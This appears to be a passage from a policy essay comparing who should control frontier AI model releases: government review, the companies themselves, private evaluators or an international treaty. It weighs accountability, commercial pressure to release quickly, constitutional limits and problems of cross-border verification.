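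Some people prefer to have one overseer clearly in charge. Third Way argues for compulsory government review before release, with the power to refuse, because companies can leave a voluntary system at any time. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, says the question is whether democratic institutions or the people who hold AI's power will write its rules. Only a government can both compel a company and be voted out over how it does so. But putting the government in sole charge would also make its mistakes harder to correct, and the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX shows how serious those mistakes can be.

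Supporters of company control reply that the government has no settled standard to apply. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on the administration's control of releases in 2026, argues that a safety standard could become irrelevant within months. Developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, and every week of delay cuts into that period. The lost time is a good argument against slow reviews of models that turn out to be safe, but a weaker one when a model is dangerous, because the company collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

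Private evaluators could take charge instead. They can combine expertise with some independence, work in several countries and keep the same standards after an election. They are also the most popular choice in some polls. But they would need a legal right to enter companies and stop releases, and giving a private body those powers would raise the constitutional problem that Frazier describes.

The argument for putting a treaty first is that the other three options have no authority across borders. If Koonin is right that no country can limit AI's abilities alone, a strict national law may only move dangerous work abroad. But Koonin also sees verification and national self-interest as basic obstacles to controlling AI development, and both apply especially to a treaty. Even a successful treaty would rely on national governments to inspect companies and on companies to run most of the tests.
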